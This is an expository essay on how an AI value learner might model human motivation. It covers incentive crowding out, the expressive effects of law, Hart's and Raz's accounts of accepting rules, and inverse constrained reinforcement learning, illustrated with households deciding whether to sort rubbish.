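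In *Financial Incentives and Performance*, Cala, Havranek and colleagues (2022) examined 1,568 estimates from 44 experimental studies in economics. They converted each estimate into a partial correlation, which measures how closely performance follows the incentive when other factors are held constant (0 means no relation). The average was 0.046. This is probably too high, because economists expect incentives to work and are more likely to publish results that agree. By one of their estimates, positive and significant results are almost three times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. After correcting for this, they estimated an average of about 0.02. When they also allowed for differences between the studies, the average was 0.07 in laboratory experiments and indistinguishable from zero in the field.

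A zero does not prove that crowding out cancels incentives everywhere, because it could also mean that people hardly respond to sums of this size. A learner had the same difficulty with the slope of D's log-odds. Comparing tasks that engage people's altruism with tasks they do only for money can help separate these explanations, since the latter have no social motive to crowd out. The average estimate was 0.046 for the altruistic tasks and 0.037 for the others. Weighting each study equally, instead of each estimate, reverses the order, with 0.037 for the altruistic tasks and 0.061 for the others. These averages are not corrected for publication bias, and they give no consistent sign that payment works less well in tasks that engage altruism.

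### Giving to charity

*Do private incentives crowd out public good donations?* (Lancker, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) reports a cleaner test of separability, conducted in rural Senegal. The experiment's 2,058 participants received real money and could donate some of it to a public good, once with a private reward for donating and once without. The reward grew with the donation only up to a threshold. Someone who gives more than the threshold therefore earns nothing extra for the amount above it, and if her motives are separable, the reward gives her no reason to give less. But people who gave more than the threshold without the reward gave 13 per cent less with it.

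The decline was largest among the most generous donors, as the crowding model predicts. It was also much larger for people who played the rewarded game second. When the reward came first, donations in the two games differed little, and Lancker and colleagues infer from this that the effect largely disappears once the reward does. But a general tendency to give less the second time would also widen the difference between the two orders, so this evidence about persistence is only suggestive.

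Steward, Macis and colleagues (2026), in *Incentives and prosocial discomfort*, asked 31 people in Baltimore to accept mild electric shocks in return for donations of $0 to $20 to a charity of their choice. In one phase, participants could also earn up to $10 for themselves. Payment made them more willing overall to accept shocks but less responsive to the size of the donation, so the two rewards together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects.

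This pattern alone does not refute separability. Under the logit formula, adding 1 to a log-odds of 0 raises the chance of acceptance by 23 percentage points, and adding another 1 raises it by only 15, even though the motives combine by simple addition. Participants accepted 81 per cent of the offers that had any reward, which leaves limited room for increases. Steward and colleagues argue that a ceiling cannot fully explain the pattern, because it also holds at donation levels where people did not accept every offer.

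The $0 offers in the paid phase are more telling. They had the same terms as offers in the unpaid phase, but participants generally accepted them less often. Fixed rewards for money, charity and pain can't explain this difference. Either the possibility of payment had changed how participants thought about the choice, or a $0 offer seemed poor compared with the others. The experiment is too small for a reliable estimate of how long the change lasts.

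One replication offers some reassurance that findings of this kind are not flukes. Steward and colleagues describe an experiment by Chao in which people donated more when the design drew less attention to an unattractive gift than when they saw a picture of it. The replication record in FORRT's *Demotivating incentives and motivation crowding out in charitable giving* lists one attempt to repeat Chao's 2017 study, by Holzmeister and colleagues in 2024, and counts it as successful. The record gives no effect sizes, so it supports the existence of the effect but not a particular size.

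### Vaccination and conservation

Crowding out is harder to find when people also have a selfish reason to act. In *Why Incentives Don't Crowd Out Prosocial Motivation*, Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2025) suggest that this is because people like to show that they are public-spirited, and a payment makes this harder to show because they might be acting for the money. But someone who gets vaccinated might already be doing it to protect herself, so a payment makes little difference to what her act shows. As they predicted, they found no crowding out in their experiment when motives were mixed in this way. If they are right, sorting rubbish is closer to charity than to vaccination, since the householder gets almost nothing from it herself, and crowding out would be more likely in D's case. However, nobody sees D's bins, so she could only be showing public spirit to herself.

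The best evidence on what happens after a payment ends comes from a vaccination study. In *Incentives, Surrogates, and Long-run Vaccination*, Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues (2026) randomly offered some of 5,324 adults in Sweden about $20 for getting a COVID-19 booster within 30 days. Of those offered the money, 45 per cent got the booster in that time, compared with 32 per cent of those with no offer. Official records showed that the gap was still 8.6 percentage points after 22 months, so the payment had persuaded some people who would not otherwise have had the booster, as well as any who only got it sooner. A year later, when health authorities offered another dose without payment, people whom the researchers had paid were no less likely to take it, which suggests that the $20 had not permanently displaced their motives.

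An American experiment seems to contradict this. *Vaccine Incentives Harm Intrinsic Motivation* (2025) reports on 513 adults hesitant about COVID-19 vaccination. One in seven would have had the vaccine without payment but declined it when the researchers asked them to consider a payment. Thinking about the money also reduced the share who considered the vaccine safe by 9 percentage points, and pro-social attitudes towards vaccination by 10. Perhaps people reasoned that nobody would pay them to take something harmless. That would be the "bad news" mechanism again. As with the day-care parents' discovery of leniency, people's beliefs would change but their values could stay the same.

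Both results may be correct. Campos-Mercade and colleagues note that earlier studies of highly hesitant groups were exceptions to the generally positive effect of payment. In Sweden, though, payment worked even among hesitant people. The Swedish study also gives a reason to distrust what people say about vaccines and money. Participants stated their intentions before they acted, and those intentions suggested that most of the incentives would have no effect and that an offer to donate $20 to charity would backfire. Their actual behaviour moved the other way. The surveys about imagined day-care fines may be unreliable for the same reason, so they are weak evidence against the field studies.

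*Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior* (Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg, 2025) combines experiments in which 2,894 people who live off natural resources made 44,540 decisions. Payments increased conservation on average, and when they ended, conservation did not fall below what it would have been without them. Vorlaufer and colleagues warn that the experiments have methodological weaknesses and may not predict how people treat a real forest. Other evidence on whether crowding out lasts is mixed. Lancker and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found no effect six years after a payment scheme ended, and three studies in which crowding out continued, including the first day-care study.

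### Typical effects and the householder D

Together, these experiments suggest that crowding out is real but limited. It appears mainly when an act benefits others and people already do it unpaid, and it usually weakens an incentive's effect without reversing it. Researchers have looked hardest for lasting effects on norms and public spirit, where the evidence is weakest. There is stronger evidence that enjoyment stays lower for a short period after the incentive ends. The day-care studies are the main exception, but one had only four weeks of data after the fine ended and the other only three, and the parents may have learned something about the owners without changing what they cared about.

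The Senegalese result gives a rough idea of a more typical D, although a donation is not the same as a value. Suppose that any fine reduces the value she places on sorting by 13 per cent, from 5 to 4.35. With the fine of 3, her total motive is 7.35, compared with the 8 an additive learner would predict. With an effort of 4 and the logit formula, she sorts in 97 per cent of weeks, and the learner predicts 98 per cent. Even if the reduction lasts after the repeal, she sorts in 59 per cent of weeks, compared with 73 per cent before the fine. With the original D, the rate would have dropped to 12 per cent.

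This D also shows why the striking failures tend to involve small sums. The fine reduces her motivation by 0.65 whatever its size, so it makes her less likely to sort only if its weight is below 0.65. The incentives that backfired in the experiments above were a fine of 10 shekels, a tenth of a shekel for each answer and, in some cases, $2 for an electric shock. A city that imposes a substantial fine can expect more sorting, and a learner that assumes separability will make only a small error about the average resident.

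An assistant serves one person, though, and an average can hide differences between people. In the 2019 contract experiment, a fine had no effect on average because the pro-social people reacted like D and the selfish ones like A. A designer who saw only the average would wrongly conclude that the fine affected neither group. A fine is most likely to displace the motives of people who cared most to begin with, and an assistant that met its owner after the fine was introduced has no record of how much she cared before.

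B's problem does not depend on any of these frequencies, because the fine never changed her motives.

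## How a law can change what people value without being enforced

When the city in the example lifted its fine, it kept the sorting rule, and a rule without a serious penalty can still affect what people do. Four Swiss cantons once had a legal duty to vote, although the fine for not voting was usually less than a dollar. When they abolished the duty, turnout fell. *Law and Norms* (Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger, 2021) describes this finding from a 2007 study by Funk. Few people would have voted just to save a dollar, so the duty probably gave them some other motive or strengthened one they already had.

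A law has an expressive effect when its message, rather than its enforcement, changes people's beliefs, norms or values. Sunstein (1996), in *On the Expressive Function of Law*, contrasts controlling behaviour directly with "making statements", and examines how lawmakers might design such statements to change social norms. He starts from the observation that nearly every action carries a meaning. A lawyer who wears a loud tie to court, for instance, shows something about how he sees himself and other people. Sunstein also argues that legislators should not enact a legal statement that would have bad consequences, however noble its message.

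A value learner has to identify whether the law changed the penalty a person expects, her beliefs about other people, the esteem she stands to gain or lose, or how much she herself values complying. Only the last of these directly changes the true reward. The others leave it unchanged, but they mean that "the penalty" includes much more than the fine.

### Coordination, information and obedience

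In *The Expressive Powers of Law* (2015), Richard McAdams argues that laws influence people through what they communicate as well as through penalties. Mitu Gulati writes in a review of the book that he sometimes asks first-year law students why people obey the law, and their first answer is always that there are penalties for disobeying.

*Aspirational Laws in Action*, by Depoorter and Tontrup, summarises McAdams's idea that a law can be a focal point, an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it too. For example, two drivers who meet at a narrow bridge both want to avoid a crash. A sign that gives one side priority settles who waits, even if no police officer ever visits the bridge. The sign changes what each driver expects the other to do, but not her wish to cross safely. Sorting rubbish needs less coordination, though a city may send a separate lorry for sorted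 rubbish only if enough households sort.

Laws can also inform people about one another's attitudes. Politicians tend to avoid laws that most voters hate, so a new law is some evidence of what the public approves of. *Laws and Norms* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2025) cites a study by Galbiati and colleagues of the British COVID-19 lockdown, which found that people had greatly underestimated public support for social distancing. After the government introduced the lockdown, many more thought that most others approved of such measures. People also moved around less, and this was associated with the change in belief rather than with the rules, which were weakly enforced. But Lane and colleagues warn that media debate can shift norms at the same time as a new law, and in this case people were also learning about a dangerous virus.

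Bénabou and Tirole also describe a laboratory experiment by Tyran and Feld in which participants could contribute to a public good and faced a penalty too small to deter a selfish person from contributing nothing. The penalty had no effect when the experimenters imposed it, but contributions rose significantly when the participants had voted for it themselves. The votes led participants to expect more from others, and these expectations largely explained what they gave, so contributions could have risen without anyone becoming more generous.

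Robert Cooter, an economist of law, goes further and argues that citizens can internalize a legal norm. Depoorter and Tontrup describe this as taking on the values that laws and court judgments express. Lane and colleagues describe it as following a norm of obedience, so that a person automatically considers legal acts appropriate and illegal ones inappropriate. These descriptions have different consequences for a value learner. If the city repeals the sorting law, a householder who has taken on the value behind it will still care about sorting, but one who has internalized obedience will stop, because her norm was to obey the law. She probably had this norm long before the city passed the sorting law, which only gave it something new to apply to.

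In a 2007 model by Kaplow and Shavell, which Bénabou and Tirole mention, a planner can spend resources to make people internalize a norm. The planner instils either guilt, which works like a tax on bad conduct, or virtue, which works like a subsidy for good conduct. A, who values sorting at 2, would sort without a fine if the planner instilled 3 of either. Guilt would leave her worse off than virtue, just as B is worse off than C.

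These theories explain only part of why people obey the law. Rasmusen, who reviewed McAdams's book together with a more sceptical one by Frederick Schauer, thinks coercion is the main reason, whether it works directly or by supporting norms that people have internalized. But he also thinks a considerable part of law serves other purposes, including coordinating people and giving them information.

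### Adding esteem to the additive model

Bénabou and Tirole combine a person's own value, her material incentive and her reputation in one formula:

*U = (ve − c + y)a + εā + μ(E[v | a, y] − v̄)*.

Here *a* is 1 if she complies and 0 if she does not, *c* is the effort, and *y* is the material incentive, such as a fine she avoids. Her own value of complying is *ve*, where *v* is how public-spirited she is and *e* is how much the act matters to her. Each person who complies benefits others by *ε*, and *ā* is the share of people who comply, so *εā* is what she gains from everyone's compliance, which her own choice barely affects.

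The last term is her reputation. Other people see what she does and know the incentive she faces, and from these they estimate her *v*. She gains if their estimate, *E[v | a, y]*, is above the population's average, *v̄*, and loses if it is below. The weight *μ* is how much her reputation matters to her.

She therefore complies when

*ve + y + Δ ≥ c*,

where *Δ* is the extra esteem she gets by complying. This is the additive model with one more term, and the size of that term depends on what everyone else does. Suppose that ten households have a *v* of 1, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6 and 9, and that *μ* is 1. If only the household with 9 sorts, people estimate a sorter's *v* at 9 and a non-sorter's at about 4.6, so sorting earns 4.4 in esteem. If everyone sorts except the household with 1, the difference is 4.4 again, because people now think very badly of a non-sorter. But if the top five sort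 and the bottom five do not, the averages are 6 and 4, and sorting earns only 2.

Esteem can also make a temporary change in motives look permanent. Britain replaced its local property tax with a very unpopular poll tax in 1990, and evasion rose from about 3 per cent to about 15. The poll tax ended in 1993, but evasion was still above its old level in 2009. Besley, Jensen and Persson explain this with a version of the model in which evasion becomes less shameful as more people evade. A learner that watched one taxpayer throughout might see the same pattern as in D's lasting case, even though the value she herself placed on paying could have recovered as soon as the poll tax ended, while the shame of not paying took much longer to return.

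Neighbours in the sorting example cannot see the bins, but in Bénabou and Tirole's model a person can be her own audience. She judges her character by her conduct and feels pride or shame accordingly. B's guilt of 5 could arise this way. If so, it depends on how many other people she thinks sort. It would shrink if she learned that half the city had stopped sorting, because not sorting would no longer be a sign that she is a bad citizen.

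In this model, a law changes behaviour because lawmakers often know things that citizens do not, and citizens draw conclusions from the incentive the lawmakers choose. Passing the law never changes anyone's *v*. If lawmakers know that nearly everyone already complies, they can show this by setting a low fine, which implies that only disreputable people need one. If they know that an act does more harm than people think, they can set a high fine to show it. This raises *e* for people who care about consequences, so their own value of complying rises even though they are no more public-spirited.

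The model also shows how little a learner can infer from compliance rates. Call *v∗* the level of *v* at which a person is just willing to comply. The esteem at stake depends on where *v∗* lies in relation to everyone else's values. If all of those rise by *θ*, and everyone knows it, the condition for *v∗* becomes

*v∗e + y + Δ(v∗ − θ) = c*.

Writing *w* for *v∗ − θ* turns this into

*we + (y + θe) + Δ(w) = c*,

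which is the original condition with the incentive increased by *θe*. The same share of people comply in either case. A learner that only counts how many households sort therefore cannot distinguish a city whose residents have become more public-spirited from one that has raised its fine.

### Four explanations for one householder

Suppose a neighbouring city passes a sorting law with no fine and no inspectors. Before the law, F, who lives there, had a motive of 3 to sort, but she didn't because the effort is 4. After the law, her motive is 5, so she sorts. Her motive could have increased for several reasons.

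F may have started to care more about sorting, so that her own value for it rose from 3 to 5. She may still value it at 3 but think there is a one-in-ten chance that the city will introduce a fine of 20 and apply it to her. She may value sorting at 10 multiplied by the share of sorted rubbish that the plant really recycles, and have raised her estimate of that share from 30 per cent to 50 because of the law. Or she may care only about her neighbours' respect. They can't see her bins, but the subject comes up and she can't lie convincingly. She counts it as a loss of 10 if all of them think less of her for not sorting, and the law has raised her estimate of the share who would think less of her from 30 per cent to 50.

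The table gives her motive after three further events.

| What the law changed | The city convinces her that it will never fine anyone | The plant turns out to recycle 30 per cent | A survey finds that 30 per cent of neighbours disapprove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own value | 5: sorts | 5: sorts | 5: sorts |
| The fine she expects | 3: stops | 5: sorts | 5: sorts |
| Her belief about the plant | 5: sorts | 3: stops | 5: sorts |
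| Her belief about the neighbours | 5: sorts | 5: sorts | 3: stops |

A learner can therefore find out which explanation is true, but not from the householder's bins alone. Ruling out a fine would show only whether she complied because she feared one.

If the neighbours are the explanation, a designer who knows all this can still enter the 2 under penalty, belief or reward, and the total is 5 in each case. The designer can enter it under penalty because disapproval is an external penalty and F now expects more of it. It can go under belief because F still gives respect an importance of 10 and only her estimate of the neighbours has changed. Or it can go under reward because F herself wants the respect of the people she lives among, and sorting now does more to earn it.

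Entering it as a belief gives the best predictions, because the designer can then update the number when the survey comes out. An assistant could also tell F if she is wrong about her neighbours. But this does not settle whether the assistant should help her keep their respect or discount her wish for it as social pressure.

### Norms on either side of a legal limit

Laws and moral opinions often change together, which makes it hard to tell which causes the other. Bilz and Nadler call this a chicken-and-egg problem. Lane and colleagues avoid it by studying laws with a precise limit. Where the blood alcohol limit for drivers is 0.08 per cent, a driver at 0.081 per cent is breaking the law but is almost no more dangerous than a legal driver at 0.079 per cent. We would not expect a norm that had developed without the law to change at exactly that point, so if people rate the two drivers very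 differently, the law must be responsible.

Lane and colleagues asked participants to read short descriptions of acts just inside or just outside a legal limit and rate how socially appropriate they were. Participants were paid for ratings that matched other people's. In the first experiment, with 1,248 people in Britain, ratings dropped sharply at the limit for sex with minors, selling alcohol to minors and bringing undeclared cash into the country. The drop was small or absent for drink driving and speeding, perhaps because people think these drivers are less likely to have broken the law on purpose. Arbitrary limits with no legal meaning did not produce a drop. In the published version, which covers 7,000 people in Britain, the United States and China, Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2023) conclude that laws can causally influence norms.

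This is strong evidence about norms, but it doesn't show that anyone's own values changed. As in Niszczota and Antoniou's study, the payment gave participants a reason to hide any private disagreement. Lane and colleagues also distinguish social norms from personal opinions.

Their explanation also depends on enforcement. Someone who sells alcohol to a customer just under the legal age risks a fine and a criminal record for a small profit, so observers conclude that he cares little about harming others. In a further experiment, participants saw people on the wrong side of a limit as less trustworthy, honest and altruistic. But if the seller risked nothing, his choice would reveal no more about him than selling to a slightly older customer would. By this explanation, a law that nobody enforced would produce no drop.

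### Personal judgements of illegal acts

In other experiments, people give their own moral views. "Between law and conscience", by Kara-Yakoubian, Fugelsang and Walker, reports four experiments with 1,053 participants, which Kara-Yakoubian (2026) summarises in *Breaking the law makes people seem less moral*. Participants read descriptions of ten acts in fictitious countries, such as burning a flag, hunting deer or abandoning a shopping trolley, and rated how wrong each was from 1 to 7. They rated the same act as more wrong when it was described as illegal, and also thought worse of the person who did it.

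The effect remained when the person had broken the law by accident, and when the law came from a totalitarian government in which citizens had no say. Such a law is poor evidence of what citizens approve of, so participants were probably doing more than inferring public opinion. *Law and moral order* (2018) found something similar in four studies of ethically questionable conduct. People judged the conduct more leniently if the authorities had closed the case or exonerated the person than if they had indicted or convicted him. This held whether or not participants considered the legal system legitimate. An indictment affected judgements about as much as a conviction, although it carries no sentence.

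Kara-Yakoubian's fourth experiment supports the opposite conclusion. Some participants also learned whether local residents considered the act acceptable. When the residents' view and the law conflicted, the effect of legality was no longer significant. This situation is close to the last column of F's table, where she learns what her neighbours really think, and the result suggests that beliefs about approval explain much of the law's effect. Legality may still have had a small effect of its own, which the experiment could have missed because it divided 321 people between three conditions.

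*Between Law and Conscience*, a preprint reporting three experiments with 1,226 participants, proposes that people use legal status as a shortcut when judging an act. Someone who has not thought much about deer hunting may assume that a country which bans it has a reason. Her values need not change, because she may already disapprove of harmful acts and take the ban as evidence of harm. Legal status had the most influence on participants who consider respect for authority a moral virtue. For them, disobeying may be part of what makes the act wrong, as it is for the householder who has internalized obedience. Participants judged strangers in an imaginary country and gave up nothing themselves, so the ratings do not show what anyone would sacrifice to comply.

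The strongest evidence of a change in personal attitudes comes from an experiment on rulings that posed no threat to the participants. In *Shaping societal norms*, Chen and Yeh (2025) hired data-entry workers and randomly assigned them to transcribe news reports of either progressive or conservative decisions in American obscenity cases. Workers who transcribed progressive decisions became more liberal in their sexual attitudes. Their perception of the prevailing norms also shifted, but their reported behaviour did not.

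The workers' own attitudes changed, and so did their beliefs about other people. The rulings may have changed what the workers value, with conduct taking longer to follow, or the workers' attitudes may have shifted only because they wanted to agree with everyone else. Either F's own value or her belief about the neighbours could therefore explain a result like Chen and Yeh's. Correcting the workers' beliefs about the norm and then asking about their attitudes again would help to distinguish the two explanations.

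### A smoking ban that nobody enforced

Depoorter and Tontrup observed what people did under a law that nobody enforced. A bistro in Lower Saxony, Germany, had a main room where the staff strictly enforced the public smoking ban, and a second room where they never did. Smoking in the second room was legal only when a sign was on the door, and the researchers randomly chose the days it was up. Guests smoked there either way, and nearly all the non-smokers who sat there said they had expected it. The researchers measured how long non-smokers stayed and how much they spent, treating each group as one observation.

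| | Observations | Average stay | Average spending per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second room, smoking legal | 81 | 66 minutes | €10.15 |
| Second room, smoking banned but tolerated | 76 | 54 minutes | €6.78 |
| Main room, ban enforced | 87 | 69 minutes | €9.67 |

Non-smokers in the second room left 12 minutes earlier and spent a third less when the smoking was illegal, even though a particle counter recorded about a fifth less smoke on those days. On the days with the ban, non-smokers stayed an average of 52 minutes when they shared the room with a smoker and 59 when they did not. These figures are less certain than 244 observations would suggest, because each condition ran on only three days and guests on the same day may have had other things in common.

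The guests' stated attitudes hardly differed. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their sensitivity to smoke 1.89 with the ban and 2.04 without it, and the importance of protection from smoke 2.57 and 2.64. They faced no penalty themselves, and the ban does not seem to have convinced them that smoke was more harmful. Depoorter and Tontrup conclude that people suffer when others violate their rights, even if they don't mind the behaviour itself. On this explanation, the guests could have disliked being wronged just as much without the ban, and the ban changed what counted as a wrong. An assistant that watched its owner only on the days with the sign would conclude that smoke does not bother her. It would then book the second room on a day without the sign, and she would leave early.

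The smokers also seem to have responded to the ban, since there was less smoke even though staff never asked them to stop. Depoorter and Tontrup suggest that annoyed guests may reprimand smokers or demand enforcement. A law that starts without a penalty could therefore acquire one, and a learner that arrived later would struggle to tell how much of the smokers' restraint came before the reprimands.

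All these experiments compare people who differ in one law, or in one sentence about a law, so they cannot measure the effect of living under a legal system for a lifetime. Nadler (2017) argues that norms and values "cannot be readily separated from the demands of law", because law, social influence and the groups people belong to shape their attitudes together. The bistro's guests were accustomed to smoke in public places, and the ban was new to them. Someone born later may hate the idea of smoking in a restaurant partly because of the ban, but like the woman who grew up under the sorting fine, she has no earlier attitude to compare with her current one.

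## Hart's internal point of view and rules accepted as reasons

In each explanation of why F started sorting, she had something new to want or avoid. She might also sort simply because it is now the rule, just as a chess player moves her bishop diagonally without any desire for diagonals or aversion to other squares. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that many people treat laws this way and that sanction-based theories of law had left them out.

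### The bad man and the puzzled man

The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that by law he meant "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". He suggested looking at the law from the viewpoint of a bad man, who cares only about what will happen to him if he breaks it. To the bad man, "you must sort your rubbish" is a forecast that he will lose 3 if he doesn't. Once the city lifts the fine, he has no penalty to forecast, so he ignores the rule even though it is still law.

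In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart asked why a theory of law should not also account for the "puzzled man", who is willing to do what the law requires once someone tells him what that is. He can't learn this from a forecast of fines. Treating law as such a forecast also misdescribes what judges do. A judge who declares a rule valid is giving part of her reason for her decision, so it would be odd to say that she is predicting it.

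In *Legal Design for the "Good Man"*, Stone (2016) points out that many people conform to rules simply because they are the rules, even against their self-interest. She notes that economic analysts of law usually concentrate on the bad man, which seems sensible because the good man will obey anyway. The designer who subtracts a fine from A's motives also has someone close to the bad man in mind.

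How many people are like the puzzled man is an empirical question. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer doubted that the internal point of view describes many real people, a challenge that *The Force of Norms?* examines in light of behavioural economics. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, ran four series of online experiments with 14,034 participants. In the baseline experiments, 55 to 70 per cent conformed to an arbitrary rule at a cost to themselves. Because an arbitrary rule protects nothing, these people can't have followed it to protect something they valued. Some may have followed it because they thought others expected them to, which is why Gächter and colleagues treat respect for rules and social expectations as separate influences.

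### What it takes to accept a rule

Hart called the puzzled man's attitude the internal point of view. Shapiro (2006), in *What Is the Internal Point of View?*, argues that readers often mistake this for the view of any insider. The bad man is an insider too, since he lives under the law and has to decide what to do about it, but he doesn't accept the rule as a standard of conduct.

Shapiro describes acceptance by how people show it. A person who accepts a rule intends to follow it. She criticises people who break it, using words such as "ought" and "wrong", and does not object when others criticise them too. Someone who accepts the rule that men must take off their hats in church will say "you ought to take off your hat", while a visiting anthropologist will say "they have a rule about hats". A person can accept a rule without feeling compelled to follow it.

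Hart also described an observer who records only how often people comply and how often penalties follow when they don't. He called this the "extreme" external point of view. A value learner that has only records of bins and fines is in the same position. An observer can do better by also describing people's attitudes, which he can do without sharing them, as Hart did when he wrote about law.

A person can accept a rule without valuing what it protects. Hart allowed that people may accept a legal system out of long-term self-interest, concern for others, an unreflecting traditional attitude or "the mere wish to do as others do". They may even accept rules they realise are morally objectionable. Shapiro adds that judges might apply the law simply to collect their pay. A learner therefore can't infer from someone's acceptance of the sorting rule that she cares about recycling.

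Pettit (2018), in *Social Norms and the Internal Point of View*, imagines a society without norms and argues that rules of cooperation would emerge there because people want good reputations. Its members would come to see these rules as norms and would not find their demands unwelcome. They would teach the norms to newcomers and commit themselves to following them, which would entitle others to censure anyone who failed to do so. Such people are closer to C than Hart's minimum requires. But Pettit is describing rules that benefit the whole group, and he says objectionable norms would probably emerge as well.

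Shapiro's signs of acceptance can also mislead. In *The Internal Aspect of Social Rules*, Perry discusses an objection by the philosopher Geoffrey Warnock. When a slow bowler is bowling, cricketers move closer to the batsman, criticise teammates who don't, and say they ought to have done so. Cricket has no rule about this, and the players just think it is good cricket. Similarly, C might criticise a neighbour for not sorting because she thinks sorting worthwhile, and would do so even in a city without any rule.

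The umpire is a better example of acceptance. He ends the over after six balls even when a seventh would be more exciting, because the merits of another ball "do not come into it". Perry concludes that to accept a rule is to treat it as true that people ought to follow it, whether or not one believes this. He compares this to a sales assistant who doesn't believe that the customer is always right, but acts on the idea during opening hours because her job requires it. She can start or stop whenever she decides to. People can't change their beliefs or most of their desires this way, so nobody can come to like sorting rubbish just by deciding to.

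### A householder with no entry in the table

Suppose G moves to the city after the fine is repealed and reads in a leaflet that residents must sort. She has no opinion about recycling and would feel no guilt about breaking the rule. But she follows the local rules wherever she lives, so she sorts.

A private collector now offers 2 to anyone who hands over their rubbish unsorted, against the rule. B accepts, since she gets −4 by sorting and 2 − 5 = −3 by taking the money and feeling guilty. C accepts too, because she gets 5 − 4 = 1 by sorting and 2 by taking the money. G turns the offer down without working out what it is worth to her.

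G's acceptance of the rule is hard to place in either column of the additive model. It doesn't seem to be something she wants, because she would stop sorting the day the city repealed the rule and would not miss sorting. It isn't a penalty she fears, because nobody would punish her and her conscience would not trouble her. If the designer enters 0 in both columns, the model predicts that she will stop sorting, since her motive is 0 and the effort is 4. A split into reward and penalty therefore seems unable to represent her reason to sort.

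The philosopher Joseph Raz offered an explanation of how such a reason works. In his terms, first-order reasons are ordinary reasons for or against an action, which a person can weigh against each other. A second-order reason is about which first-order reasons to act on, and an exclusionary reason is a second-order reason for leaving some of them out. On this account, the rule removes G's effort of 4 from her deliberation rather than outweighing it.

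Hoeft, Kurschilgen and Mill (2025) explain in *Norms as obligations* why Raz thought this could be sensible. People often weigh reasons badly or fail to coordinate, and an authority may be able to do both better on their behalf. If the city council already considered residents' effort when it made the rule, G would count her effort twice by subtracting it again every week.

An exclusionary reason may exclude some considerations and not others. G's rule might bar her from considering her own effort and money but allow her to abandon the bins if a neighbour needs her help. Raz's view is still controversial. As Perry notes, most moral philosophers think a person ought to do whatever the balance of all her reasons favours, and several have argued against exclusionary reasons. But these arguments mainly concern whether G is right to reason as she does, while a value learner only needs to know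 whether she does reason that way.

### The economist's reply

Economists can reply that G's acceptance has a size after all. Cooter (2006), in *The Intrinsic Value of Obeying a Law*, treats Hart's internal viewpoint as a preference for performing one's legal obligations. The preference is intrinsic, so a person who has it does not obey in order to get something else, and she shows how strong it is by what she will give up to obey. Cooter, in *Expressive Law and Economics*, says much the same about internalized norms, which people will pay to uphold. Researchers could therefore raise the price of obedience step by step and record when each person gives in. With *k* for the value of obeying, a person sorts when

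*v + p + k > c*,

and the designer's only problem is to measure *k*.

Baurmann (2009), in *The Internal Point of View as a Rational Choice?*, asks how far economics can go without adding a taste for obedience. He distinguishes four versions of the internal point of view:

- In the enforcement sense, a person wants others to follow the rule. A selfish householder can easily want this, since she benefits when other people sort.
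- In the compliance sense, she also wants to follow it herself, provided that enough others do. Selfish people can have this attitude when following the rule pays, as it does for rules about which side of the road to drive on.
- In the commitment sense, she is willing to follow the rule if others do, even when breaking it would pay.
- In the categorical sense, she follows it whatever others do and whether or not it pays.

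Baurmann argues that only the first attitude is logically necessary for a social rule to exist, so Hart has not refuted the economic approach. But he accepts that self-interest can't explain the last two. He expects selfish people to break a rule when nobody can see them or when one person's contribution makes no difference. Both conditions hold for sorting, so G must have one of the last two attitudes. To describe her, an economist has to follow Cooter and add *k*.

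H has no other motive to sort but places a value of 20 on obeying the rule and weighs that against everything else. G, by contrast, disregards her own effort and money but will leave the bins if somebody needs her.

| Week | What she gives up by sorting | H | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | effort of 4 | sorts | sorts |
| After a large party | effort of 12 | sorts | sorts |
| The collector makes a much better offer | effort of 4 and money worth 26 | stops | sorts |
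| A neighbour needs help before the lorry comes | effort of 4 and a good turn worth 10 | sorts | stops |

In the first two weeks, no observer could tell the women apart. If H follows the logit formula with σ equal to 1, her log-odds of sorting in an ordinary week are 20 − 4 = 16, so she fails to sort about once in nine million weeks. Even if every week followed a party, she would fail about once in 57 years. In general, if the burden of following a rule never exceeds some maximum, a weight well above that maximum produces the same choices as a rule that nothing can outweigh. Watching someone when the stakes are low therefore shows only that her *k* is large.

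The women differ in the third week because of how much is at stake. An assistant that modelled G as H would accept the collector's offer on her behalf, and G would be appalled. In the fourth week, the women differ because of the kind of thing at stake. The total at stake is only 14, less than half of the 30 that G gave up in the third week, yet she stops because her rule never barred her from considering other people's needs. No single value of *k* can reproduce her choices in both weeks, since it would have to be above 30 in the third and below 14 in the fourth.

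An economist has two good answers. First, G probably has a price, and she might well accept if the collector offered her enough to buy a house. A follower of Raz could say that she had then given up the rule instead of weighing it against the money, but the contents of her bins would be the same either way. Second, a more flexible formula fits her choices exactly. It ignores her effort and money when a rule applies and otherwise gives them their usual importance.

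The second answer keeps the utility function but gives up separability. How much G's money counts now depends on whether there is a rule, much as the value D placed on sorting depended on whether there was a fine. The designer can represent G's acceptance as a number, as long as it isn't added to the others.

### Inferring what people will not do

Cooter puts an accepted rule among a person's preferences, but some engineers treat rules as constraints. Inverse constraint learning, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) define it in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, uses experts' behaviour to infer the implicit constraints they adhere to. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a programmer writes the "do this" part as a simple reward, and the program learns the "do not do that" part from demonstrations. In one example, a program earns more reward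 the closer it gets to a goal in the bottom-left corner of a map, so it takes the lower bridge. If human demonstrators always used another bridge, even though it earned them less reward, the program could infer that the lower one was off limits.

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) formalizes this idea by choosing the constraints that make the demonstrations most likely. Suppose a learner knows that sorting takes an effort of 4 and assumes that G has no other relevant wants. Under the logit formula, G would sort in only 1.8 per cent of weeks, and the chance of her sorting four weeks running is about one in ten million. If leaving rubbish unsorted is not an option for her, that chance is 1, so the learner concludes that leaving it unsorted is forbidden.

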